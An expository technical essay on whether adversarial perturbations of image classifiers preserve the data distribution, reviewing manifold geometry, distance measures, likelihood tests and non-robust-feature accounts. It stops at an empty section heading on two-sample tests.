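# Do adversarial perturbations preserve the data distribution? Checking class structure in embeddings

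## What it would mean for a perturbed data set to keep its distribution

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a given classifier err. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) raised or lowered the pixel values of a panda photograph by 0.007. This is about one step of an ordinary 8-bit image file on the scale used by GoogLeNet, the image classifier they attacked. The altered photograph looks the same to a human viewer, but GoogLeNet classified it as a gibbon. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses this result as its first illustration.

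Running such an attack on every image in a data set produces a second, perturbed set. Does this set still follow the distribution of the first, and are its classes still grouped together? If perturbed images are statistically unlike natural ones, a detector could identify them, and the classifier is failing on inputs unlike anything in its training data. Goodfellow and colleagues leaned toward this view, comparing classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work well on natural data but fail at points of low probability. If the perturbed images instead follow the same distribution as the clean ones, no detector that uses only the images can beat chance. But "the same distribution" can mean several things, and the answer depends on which one is meant.

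### The bound and the attacks

The perturbation bound, epsilon (ε), usually limits the largest change to any single pixel value (the max norm), with values on a scale from 0 to 1. Sometimes it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change instead, and the two measures give very different numbers for the same perturbation. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. If each value changes by 3/255 (about 0.012), the whole change has a Euclidean length of 0.65.

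Four attacks recur throughout the literature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step in which every pixel value moves by the full ε, in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss $L$ on the original label $y$:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

The basic iterative method (BIM), from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), repeats that step at a smaller size and clips the result each time to keep it within ε of the original. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is similar but starts from a random point inside the bound. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) put it forward in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), has no fixed bound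 and searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier err.

Each combination of classifier, attack and bound produces its own perturbed set, so there is no single "adversarial distribution". Steinberg and Munro (2021), in *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs*, attacked 9,276 CIFAR-10 test images that their network had classified correctly. At a bound of 3/255, the network still classified 17.2% of them correctly under FGSM and 0.5% under BIM. Under Carlini-Wagner, it classified none correctly. FGSM images lie at the edge of the permitted range, while Carlini-Wagner images stay close to the originals.

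### Images, classes and labels

P denotes the joint distribution of images x and their labels y. The marginal distribution is the distribution of images regardless of label. A class's distribution covers only the images with that label (for example, only cats).

In *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018) treat the attack as a map from (x, y) to (x\*, y), where x\* is the most damaging image within the bound and the label y is unchanged. Applying this map to an example drawn from the clean distribution P gives a draw from the perturbed distribution P′. The comparison has to be between P and P′ rather than between individual images, because two sets of clean photographs taken on different days can follow the same distribution without sharing any images.

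An attack preserves the marginal if P and P′ agree when labels are ignored. It preserves the class distributions if perturbed cats are distributed as clean cats are, and likewise for every other class. Whether it preserves the joint distribution depends on which label a perturbed image carries. This could be the clean image's label (the original label), the attacked classifier's output (the predicted label), or a label chosen by a person looking at the perturbed image. When every image keeps its original label, the class shares stay fixed, so preserving the joint distribution is equivalent to preserving every class distribution. Preserving every class distribution also preserves the marginal, but an attack can preserve the marginal while changing every class distribution.

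When perturbed inputs keep their original labels, a drop in the classifier's accuracy is enough to show that the joint distribution of inputs and labels has changed. For example, if the classifier's output matches the label with probability 0.95 for clean pairs and 0.05 for perturbed pairs, the probability of a match differs by 0.90 between the two joint distributions. They therefore cannot be the same, and the distribution of at least one class must have changed. It remains open whether the marginal distribution of inputs changes, whether the class distributions change in another model's representation, and whether the joint distribution changes when someone assigns new labels.

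### Short moves and changed probabilities

Whether a tiny perturbation leaves the distribution nearly the same depends on how one measures the difference between distributions.

Transport distance (also called Wasserstein or earth-mover distance) measures how far probability mass has to move to turn one distribution into another. The version that fits a perturbation bound uses the longest distance that any mass moves. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) uses this version to define an adversary that may replace each class's distribution with any other within ε. A data set whose images are each perturbed by at most ε always meets this condition, because pairing each clean image with its perturbed version moves no mass farther than ε, and the transport distance is the minimum over all possible pairings. Tu and colleagues use the same argument for versions that average the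 distances moved. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) builds on this view by recasting the attacker's problem as a search for one transport map that solves it for all samples at once.

Total variation measures something else, the largest disagreement about the probability of any event B:

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P, Q) = \sup_{B} |P(B) - Q(B)|$$

Total variation is 0 when the distributions are identical, and 1 when some event is certain under one and has probability zero under the other. *Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems* (2024) gives an equivalent definition in which total variation is the lowest probability, over all ways of pairing draws from P with draws from Q, that the two members of a pair differ. This definition counts only whether they differ, not how far apart they are, so limiting perturbations to size ε does not limit total variation.

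Suppose that every clean point has last coordinate 0, and an attack adds 0.001 to that coordinate. Each point moves only 0.001, but the total variation distance between the clean and perturbed distributions is 1, the largest possible value, because the last coordinate is always 0 before the attack and never 0 after it. A detector that checks only this coordinate can therefore identify every perturbed point without error. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, work through the same situation with points on a vertical line that shifts sideways by θ. The transport distance is |θ|, which shrinks continuously to 0 as θ approaches 0, while total variation stays at 1 until the lines coincide, when it drops to 0.

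One might object that this trades on infinitely precise numbers, while real image files have 256 levels per pixel value. On a finite set of points there is indeed an inequality between the two measures, which *GANs with Conditional Independence Graphs* (2020) sets out: total variation is at most the average transport distance divided by the smallest gap between distinct points. For 8-bit images the smallest gap is 1/255 in the max norm. A bound of ε = 1/255 thus guarantees only that total variation is at most 1, which was true anyway, and any smaller bound permits no change at all. The objection does not get far. (The opposite inequality is more useful: on a bounded space, small total variation does force a small average transport distance.)

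Steinberg and Munro rounded their FGSM and BIM images to 256 levels but left the Carlini-Wagner images unrounded, because the changes were so small that rounding essentially undid the attack. The unrounded images can contain pixel values that no CIFAR-10 file contains. Checking for such values would separate them from clean images, so total variation can be near 1 because of a trivial difference in pixel values, regardless of what the images show.

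### The data manifold

The example with the zero coordinate simplifies a common assumption about natural images, which is that they lie near a surface of far fewer dimensions than pixel space, called the data manifold. Almost every point in pixel space looks like static, and photographs take up a tiny part of the space. In the example, the manifold is the plane where the last coordinate is 0. A perturbation is on-manifold if it moves an image along the surface and off-manifold if it moves the image away from it. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, include two related ideas in their list of proposed explanations for adversarial examples. The first is that perturbed images lie where the data distribution has low probability. The second is a variant in which attacks push images at right angles to the manifold, into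 regions that no training image could have come from. Experiments are needed to determine whether real attacks do this.

If clean data lie exactly on the manifold, moving images off it changes the marginal distribution. Moving them along it can also change the marginal, because the manifold determines where images can lie but not how densely. For example, an attack might move every cat image along the manifold to a point just past the border with dogs. The perturbed images would then be concentrated near the border, where clean images may be scarce.

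### Two Gaussian classes that change places

The following example shows how much a perturbation can change the classes while preserving the marginal distribution. There are two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1, in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. Each coordinate of a point equals 0.05 × y plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. This simplifies a model from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), and *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) analyses a similar one.

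Guessing the class from the sign of a single coordinate succeeds only 52% of the time, but combining all 3,072 coordinates is much more accurate. The best classifier adds up the coordinates and takes the sign of the total. The total has mean ±0.05 × 3,072 = ±153.6 and standard deviation √3,072 ≈ 55.4, so each class centre lies 2.77 standard deviations from the boundary. The classifier's accuracy is therefore Φ(2.77), or about 99.7%, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

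FGSM with ε = 0.10, applied to this classifier, moves every point by 0.10 per coordinate towards the other class. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that for a linear classifier of this type, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation in the max norm. The mean of class +1 in each coordinate changes from +0.05 to 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, and the mean of class −1 changes from −0.05 to +0.05. The noise is unchanged. Under the original labels, the classifier is now right only when the noise exceeds 2.77 standard deviations in the direction of the correct class, so accuracy is about 0.3%.

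The attack leaves the marginal distribution unchanged. Before the attack, half the points came from a Gaussian centred at +0.05 and half from one centred at −0.05. Afterwards the same is true, but the two halves have swapped places. No test on unlabelled points could therefore distinguish the two sets, whatever the sample size.

| What one compares between the clean and the perturbed set | Total variation |
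|---|---|
| Marginal distribution | 0 |
| Distribution of each class, original labels | 0.994 |
| Joint distribution, original labels | 0.994 |
| Joint distribution, predicted labels on both sets | 0 |

The direction of the perturbation matters far more here than its size. If each coordinate moved by 0.10 with a random sign, accuracy would stay at 99.7%. Sutton and colleagues measured a similar asymmetry in trained networks. They split CIFAR-10 into pairs of classes and found successful attacks on about 90% of test images (the median over pairs). They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each vulnerable image, up to twice the size of the successful attack. At least one of these caused an error on only 0.17% of those images.

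The example is a counterexample and should not be taken as a model of photographs. Its marginal is unchanged because the perturbation size, ε = 0.10, happens to equal the gap between the class means. Halving the perturbation to ε = 0.05 changes the marginal more, because it moves both classes onto a single Gaussian centred at zero. Accuracy is then 50%, and the total variation between the clean and perturbed marginals is 0.77.

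The full model of Tsipras and colleagues adds one feature, worth +1 or −1, that matches the label with a probability of, say, 95%. An adversary with a bound of 0.10 cannot flip it, so after the attack it still points to the old class while the 3,072 weak features point to the new one. The extra feature and the weak ones agree about 95% of the time in clean data and about 5% in perturbed data, so total variation between the marginals is roughly 0.9 or more, even if the adversary leaves the extra feature alone. A single feature that the attack cannot flip is therefore enough to change the distribution. Photographs presumably have many (the outline of a panda, for instance), which is a reason to doubt that real attacks reproduce the complete exchange of the simpler model.

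### What is the true label of a moved point?

Take a point from class +1 that the attack has moved. Is it still a +1?

Under one convention, a moved point keeps its original label, because the label records where the point came from. Mądry and colleagues, Tu and colleagues and Tsipras and colleagues all compute their losses this way, and Goodfellow and colleagues describe training on perturbed images as the work of a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". This convention is called constant-in-the-ball, where the ball is the set of points within ε of the original. The rival convention, exact-in-the-ball, gives a moved point the label that the true labelling rule assigns to its new location. In the Gaussian example, at a typical new position of a point originally labelled +1, the clean distribution favours −1 by odds of more than four million to one.

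Whether the classifier has failed depends on how the moved points are labelled. If they keep their original labels, it is wrong on 99.7% of them. If the true label is whichever class is more probable at the new location, it is wrong on none, because it follows that same rule. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) states more generally that an optimal classifier can have no adversarial risk under the second convention (exact-in-the-ball), while even the best classifier may have some under the first (constant-in-the-ball). Pydi and Jog add that, with two classes, zero risk under original labels is possible only if the regions the classes occupy lie at least 2ε apart. Gaussian classes overlap everywhere, so no classifier can achieve zero risk here under original labels.

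Copying a photograph's label to its perturbed version assumes that the bound is too small to turn one object into another. This is uncontroversial at ε = 0.007, but larger bounds need a justification that depends on the data. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, arguing that each pixel is roughly ink or no ink and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. No formula gives the true label of an arbitrary image, so people have to judge it. The attacked model's predicted label is no substitute, because the attack was designed to corrupt the model's predictions.

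### Pixels, the attacked model's features, and another model's features

So far the points have been raw inputs, but much of the evidence concerns feature space, the space of a network's internal activations. These activations often come from the penultimate layer, just before the output. In Steinberg and Munro's network, that layer turns each image into 512 numbers.

Features are a function of pixels, so two sets with the same distribution in pixel space have the same distribution in every feature space. Passing two sets through a network cannot increase the total variation between their distributions, but it can increase the distances between points. Goodfellow and colleagues show that if a unit has n input weights of average magnitude m, a perturbation of ε aligned with the signs of the weights shifts its activation by εmn. If the perturbation's signs are random and the weights have equal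 magnitude, the typical shift is only εm√n. For n = 3,072, the aligned perturbation shifts the activation about 55 times as far, so a small change in pixels can become a large change in features.

In the attacked model, the final layer computes the predicted label only from the penultimate layer's features. A misclassified image must therefore have features in the region that the final layer assigns to a wrong class, so finding them there only confirms that the attack worked. Features from a model that the attacker didn't use need not shift. They still can, because perturbations often fool several models at once, but a shift there is an empirical result rather than a consequence of how the attack is defined. The choice of feature space also matters for statistical tests. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses a trained classifier's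 features because a standard test on the images had missed the difference between clean and adversarial data.

### Cluster shattering and class shift

Two kinds of damage to class structure are cluster shattering and class shift. Suppose clean images of cats, dogs and trucks form three separate clusters. In cluster shattering, the attack splits the cat cluster into several smaller ones or scatters its points across the space between clusters. In class shift, the cats move in among the points of another class, such as dogs, possibly still as one compact group. An attack can do some of each. It can also do neither and still change the distribution completely. In the example with the zero coordinate, all the clusters keep their shapes and neighbours, but total variation is 1. The Gaussian example is pure class shift, since the two clusters swap members but keep their shapes and positions.

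Methods such as t-SNE and UMAP draw charts of this kind from high-dimensional points. When Steinberg and Munro applied UMAP to the penultimate layer of their attacked network, a large portion of the perturbed automobiles appeared in the truck cluster, which is class shift. The colouring affects which changes a reader notices. Without colours, only changes to the marginal can show. If points are coloured by original label, the displaced automobiles stand out against the trucks. If they are coloured by predicted label, an automobile misclassified as a truck has the trucks' colour, and the chart looks undisturbed.

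## Evidence on whether perturbed images leave the data manifold

Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so no experiment can directly check whether perturbed photographs still follow it. Researchers can instead create a data set whose distribution they know exactly, or train a second model on clean images to approximate the distribution. Unless otherwise stated, the results below concern the marginal distribution in input space (pixels, for images), and perturbed inputs keep their original labels.

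### Errors on the distribution itself

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained classifiers to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point lies on. The spheres have radii 1 and 1.3, and clean points are spread evenly over both. The label depends only on the radius, so a point that moves along its own sphere keeps its class. A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones.

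Ordinary PGD would push points off the sphere, so Gilmer and colleagues rescaled each point to its original length after every step, which kept the attack on the data manifold. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions the attack found no errors, although this doesn't prove that none exist.

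A theorem explains why rare errors can be close to almost everything. Let E be the set of misclassified points on the inner sphere, μ(E) its probability, and d(E) the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. For a given μ(E), the arrangement that keeps errors farthest away is a single round cap. But in high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's area lies close to its equator, so even a cap of tiny area reaches almost that far. One coordinate of a random point is approximately normal with variance 1/n, which gives

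$$d(E) \lesssim \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu(E))}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in ten million raises the bound only to 0.23. The bound holds for every classifier, and the trained networks came close to it.

These errors lie on the manifold, but the perturbed set need not follow the clean distribution. If the attack succeeds on every point, then every perturbed point lies in E, which contains almost no clean points, so the total variation between the two sets is almost 1. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that there is no hope of finding a characteristic that marks an adversarial example as tampered with. Their argument, that most ordinary errors also have a correctly classified point nearby, applies to telling adversarial errors from ordinary errors. But anyone who can measure the radius and compare it with the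 network's answer can easily tell perturbed points from clean ones here.

The bound explains much less about real images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set that contains 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59. A real convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so the shape of the data does not force errors to be that close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, also says that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

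Errors are avoidable even on the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses the fact that two random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart, which is 1.41 for the inner sphere and 1.84 for the outer one. Linking every pair of points closer than a threshold just above 1.41 joins the inner points into one large group and leaves the outer points isolated. A classifier built on this graph makes almost no errors, with or without an attack.

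### Directions that leave the manifold

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, base their account mainly on codimension, the number of directions that lead off the data manifold. A sphere in 500 dimensions has a codimension of one because its surface is 499-dimensional. Photographs are thought to have few directions along their manifold and thousands leading off it. The paper assumes that each class lies on its own low-dimensional manifold and that every natural point has an unambiguous label. To withstand perturbations of up to size ε, a classifier has to be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold. This tube has as many dimensions as the whole input space, even if the manifold is only a curve. Clean training data therefore provide little information about most of the tube, and a classifier that labels every natural point correctly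 can still misclassify points very close to them.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attribute the on-manifold errors in the spheres experiment to under-sampling, meaning that there were too few training points for 499 dimensions. This fits a second experiment by Gilmer and colleagues, who trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. The network separated the spheres perfectly when trained on 50 million points. When trained on one million, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length.

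Codimension leaves room for errors off the manifold, but it does not show that training puts them there. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, give a mechanism for two-layer ReLU networks trained until they converge. Their data have a d-dimensional signal embedded in a D-dimensional space. The points form clusters with nearly perpendicular centres, and each cluster has its own fixed random offset plus a little noise.

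The main step uses an earlier result that, at convergence, each neuron's weights are a weighted sum of the training points. The weights therefore have a part along the signal and a part perpendicular to it, which comes from the offsets and noise. On clean data the perpendicular part acts like a constant added to the neuron's input and is harmless. But an attacker can change the neuron's output by moving an input along the perpendicular part, without changing the signal. Haldar and colleagues prove that the perturbation needed shrinks as the gap D − d grows, and tends to zero in the max norm, while clean accuracy does not fall. Using three methods, they estimate an intrinsic dimension of 13 to 38 for MNIST (out of 784) and 9 to 32 for CIFAR-10 (out of 3,072). The theorem also implies that storing images at a higher resolution than needed makes a classifier easier to attack.

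The proof depends on the offsets. Haldar and colleagues show that if all the data lay in one flat subspace, the perpendicular weights would vanish at convergence. New clean points share the offset of their cluster, so the offset helps predict their label. In this model, the "off-manifold" directions therefore contain information about the classes.

### How perpendicular are real perturbations?

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose an explanation of how such errors arise in training. In the first phase, which they call clinging, the decision boundary moves close to the whole image manifold. It then forms shallow dimples that pass just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. This is easier than building a wall between the classes, because the network can use the many directions in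 which there are no training images. An adversarial perturbation moves an image a tiny distance straight through the nearest dimple.

They observed both phases in toy data (a line in a plane and a plane in three dimensions). For photographs, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and reconstructs it. They measured how much of a PGD perturbation lay along the flat surface spanned by small changes to the code near each image. They also ran the attack with every step confined either to this surface or to directions perpendicular to it. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used only two classes. Distances in the table are Euclidean.

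| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the surface / of the image | 16 / 784 | 128 / 3,072 | 3,584 / 150,528 |
| Length of the perturbation ÷ length of its part along the surface | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.50 |
| The same ratio expected for a random vector | 7.00 | 4.90 | 6.48 |
| Distance to an error, unrestricted attack | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.149 |
| Distance to an error, perpendicular attack | 1.05 | 0.305 | 0.152 |
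| Distance to an error, attack along the surface | 3.68 | 1.87 | 0.849 |

The perpendicular attack is almost as short as the unrestricted one, while an attack along the surface has to go 3.6 to 6.2 times as far. This is weaker support for the off-manifold account than it appears, because a random vector in 3,072 dimensions is already nearly perpendicular to any given 128-dimensional surface. CIFAR-10 is the only dataset where the perturbations lean away from the surface more than a random vector would, and the difference is small. On MNIST they lean towards it.

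The longer distances also add little separate evidence, because most of the increase follows from the surface having fewer dimensions than the image space. If the classifier is roughly linear over such short distances, confining an attack to the surface lengthens it by the ratio in the table's second row, and the measured factors (3.6, 6.2 and 5.7) are close to that ratio.

On average, the autoencoder's reconstruction of a CIFAR-10 image lies 7.88 from the original, about 26 times the length of the perturbation. For ImageNet the factor is about 260. Shamir and colleagues also give a mean squared error that, if it is per pixel value, would put the CIFAR-10 distance nearer 0.55, which is still larger than the perturbation. Measured by reconstruction distance, clean photographs are much farther from the surface than the attack moves them, so it is hard to say that the attack took them off it.

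The experiment does show that attacks along the surface look different from perpendicular ones. Attacks along the surface make changes a person would recognise, such as opening the loops of an 8 to make a 2, or recolouring a plane and shortening its wings to make a bird, while perpendicular attacks produce faint noise. On ImageNet, even the changes along the surface were too small to see. Shamir and colleagues report that Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) had already separated the two kinds. Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, and argued that on-manifold ones are generalisation errors, the same sort of mistake a classifier makes on new natural images. The sphere results fit the claim about on-manifold examples well, because on-manifold errors on the sphere disappear with enough data and a suitable model.

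### Random perturbations

Random noise also points almost entirely away from the manifold but usually doesn't cause errors, so leaving the manifold is not enough to cause one. Sutton and colleagues found that errors are rare with random perturbations up to twice the size of a successful attack, and become common only when the noise is far larger. At up to five times the size, at least one of 2,000 random draws caused an error on 2.6% of the vulnerable CIFAR-10 test images, and at up to ten times the size, on 41%. On ImageNet, attacks succeeded against 94% of images for the standard network ResNet50 and 97% for VGG19, another standard network. Random noise up to ten times as large caused errors on only 2.5% and 1.4% of the vulnerable images, respectively.

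Sutton and colleagues explain this by concentration of measure. In n dimensions, typically only about 1/√n of the length of random noise lies along any one fixed direction, the same factor of √n by which random signs fell short of aligned ones. For a CIFAR-10 image, this fraction is about 1/55, so noise ten times as long as the attack covers less than a fifth of the distance to the decision boundary.

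The explanation correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. If the boundary were perfectly flat, 2,000 noise draws at ten times the attack's length would cause an error on about 3 images in 100,000, far below the observed 41%. Real boundaries must therefore curve, or noise that strong must damage the image in other ways. Adding random noise during training barely reduced the networks' vulnerability and greatly lowered their accuracy.

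A perturbation is therefore adversarial because it follows one of the few directions in which the classifier's output changes quickly, not because it leaves the manifold. Since thousands of directions lead off the manifold, such a direction will usually point mostly off it too.

### Likelihood under a learned model

A generative model gives a more direct estimate of whether an image is unusual. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images. This model assigns a probability to each pixel value given the ones before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole image. They attacked a separate classifier with changes of up to 8 levels out of 255 per pixel value. The PixelCNN was trained without information about the classifier or the attacks, but it typically gave the perturbed images likelihoods several orders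 of magnitude lower than clean ones.

To turn a likelihood into a p-value, they ranked the new image X′ among the N training images:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : p_{\mathrm{CNN}}(X_i) \le p_{\mathrm{CNN}}(X')\}}{N+1}$$

If 500 of the 50,000 training images are no more likely than the new one, p is about 0.01. Images from the training distribution should give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and clean test images very nearly did. FGSM and BIM images deviated strongly. Images from Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, another attack that looks for the nearest misclassified image, deviated less but still clearly. An excess of small p-values is good evidence that the marginal distribution has changed. The PixelCNN doesn't have to be accurate for this test, because the same model scores both sets.

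But random noise of the same size also produced very small p-values, with little effect on the classifier's accuracy. Likelihood is sensitive to anything that makes pixels less predictable from their neighbours, and small reductions add up across an image. If a perturbation lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.1 bits per pixel value, the likelihood of a CIFAR-10 image falls by a factor of about 10⁹². A change of "several orders of magnitude" is small on this scale. Song and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to an inductive bias that many neural networks share.

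Using the test to show that an image is typical is riskier, because an atypical image can also have a high likelihood. Take 3,072 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The single most likely outcome is all heads, but a typical run has about 307 tails, give or take 17, and a run with none will never occur in practice. A test that ranks runs by likelihood would still give the all-heads run the largest possible p-value. Changing 100 tails to heads in every run would raise every run's likelihood while moving the number of tails six standard deviations below its mean. An attack that removed fine noise from images could in principle pass the test in the same way while completely changing the distribution.

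Song and colleagues also used the PixelCNN in a defence, PixelDefend, which replaces each input with a more likely image close by before classifying it. They reported 46% accuracy for an otherwise undefended classifier at ε = 0.031, and thought nobody could attack the defence directly because gradients through the whole procedure were too hard to compute. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an attack that reduced this accuracy to 9%, and reports that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier gave no extra robustness. The attack's success does not refute the likelihood measurements, because its images only had to survive purification and did not need normal likelihood. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) still starts from the premise that ordinary attacks drift off the manifold, and uses filters,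 denoisers or latent diffusion models to hold them near it.

### How much of pixel space a network accepts

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) study the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with probability above 0.9, which they call the network's perceptual manifold for that class. To sample it, they start from uniform random noise rather than a photograph and change the image step by step to raise the class probability, stopping once it passes 0.9. The resulting images generally still look like noise to people.

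They estimate the dimension of these samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ of the samples along their principal directions:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{(\sum_j \lambda_j)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

The first method's estimate of dimension equals 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and 3,072 if the variance is spread evenly over 3,072 directions. The second method compares the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which become more similar as the number of dimensions grows. It underestimates high dimensions unless the number of samples is very large.

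For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class. The neighbour method gave at least 500, compared with about 20. The headline comparison of 3,060 dimensions for the network with 20 for the human concept mixes the two methods, but the gap is large under either one. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks accept exponentially more inputs than people do, and that any image therefore lies close to every class.

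The dimensions support this less strongly than they seem to. A network's output changes continuously with its input, so if one image scores above 0.9, every image close enough to it also does, in all 3,072 directions. The region scoring above 0.9 therefore has full dimension for any network, robust or not. Uniform noise also has equal variance in every direction, so samples that start as noise and move only a little will have a participation ratio near 3,072. In a control experiment with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, a string of gibberish gave about the same dimension as real descriptions.

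The human dimension figure comes from photographs, not from asking people which inputs they would accept. A person shown a cat photograph with faint noise added in any direction would still say "cat", so the region of inputs that people call a cat also has full dimension. It is still striking that a network will confidently call noise a cat, but that concerns the region's size and shape, which the number of dimensions does not determine.

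Across 18 networks, a lower estimated dimension correlated with higher robust accuracy and a greater distance from images to the region. Salvatore and colleagues treat the dimension as the likely cause. Robustness could also lower the estimated dimension, because in a robust network the sampling procedure has to change the noise more before the class probability passes 0.9, and larger changes shared by many samples would lower the participation ratio. Salvatore and colleagues' toy model, which treats the region as an ellipsoid, also doesn't explain how such small perturbations reach it. At full dimension, the model's mean squared distance from a random point is about 50, or a distance of roughly 7, while a perturbation of 8/255 per pixel value has a length of at most 1.74.

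### Training on perturbed images with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) present the best-known challenge to the off-manifold account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They chose a target class for each training image, perturbed the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and then relabelled it with that class. The new data set looks mislabelled to a person, who might see a picture of a dog labelled "cat". If the perturbations are meaningless, a new network trained only on these images and labels should learn nothing that helps it classify clean test images correctly.

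When the target classes were chosen at random, a network trained on the perturbed images, labeled with those targets, classified 63.3% of clean test images correctly on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on a reduced version of ImageNet, compared with 95.3% and 96.6% after normal training. In a harder version, every image of a given class had the same wrong target, so the visible content consistently matched the wrong label. A network that learned only the visible content would get almost every clean image wrong, but accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet.

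Ilyas and colleagues explain this with non-robust features. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label in clean data, and non-robust if a small perturbation can cancel or reverse that correlation. On their account, the attack writes the target class's non-robust features into the image, and these also occur in clean images of that class. They give the same explanation for attacks that fool several networks. When they trained five architectures on the relabelled data, the ones that learned more from it were also fooled more often by the original network's adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) takes the result to mean that such features are real patterns in the data that people cannot recognise.

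This is evidence about what the perturbation contains, but it does not show that the perturbed images follow the clean distribution. A dog's outline with a cat's fine detail is rare in clean data, like the mismatch with the unflippable feature in the extended Gaussian example. The non-robust-feature and off-manifold accounts are therefore compatible, and Shamir and colleagues themselves suggest that non-robust features correspond to the off-manifold directions. In the model of Haldar and colleagues, the cluster offsets would count as both.

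In a reply to Ilyas and colleagues, Goh (2019) found that with random targets, a small part of the accuracy can come from robust features that leak into the new labels. Leakage can't explain the result with fixed targets, where robust features point to the wrong class. In another reply, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks and from which a new network learned nothing useful. So some adversarial perturbations are just "bugs", and the relabelling result describes what standard attacks usually produce, though other attacks can differ.

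Shamir and colleagues accept the numbers but argue for a geometric explanation. In their account, the first network's boundary passes just below the cats and just above the other class, so the attack moves cats down and the others up. A second network, trained on the moved images with swapped labels, has to separate the two groups again and ends up with nearly the same boundary. This explanation doesn't require special features in clean images. But their sketch covers two classes with opposite labels, not the random targets, and it doesn't explain why perturbations transfer between different networks.

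In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. An attacker can then change one feature a lot by changing many overlapping features slightly. On this view, a new network can learn from the relabelled images because the perturbations are mixtures of features that are useful on clean data. In small models that represent 100 features with 20 units, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally made the model more vulnerable, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. For ResNet18, an image classifier of ordinary size, they had only an indirect measure of superposition and no way to vary it, so they could show that robustness affects superposition but not that superposition affects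 robustness.

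## Statistical tests that compare clean and perturbed sets

A two-sample test compares a clean set directly with a suspect set and estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Unlike the likelihood test that Song and colleagues ran with a PixelCNN, it does not need a generative model of clean images. Unless otherwise stated, the tests below ignore labels, so they concern the marginal distribution. Some compare pixels, and others a network's features. Much of the disagreement between papers comes from that choice and from the size of the perturbations.

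### How a two-sample test works

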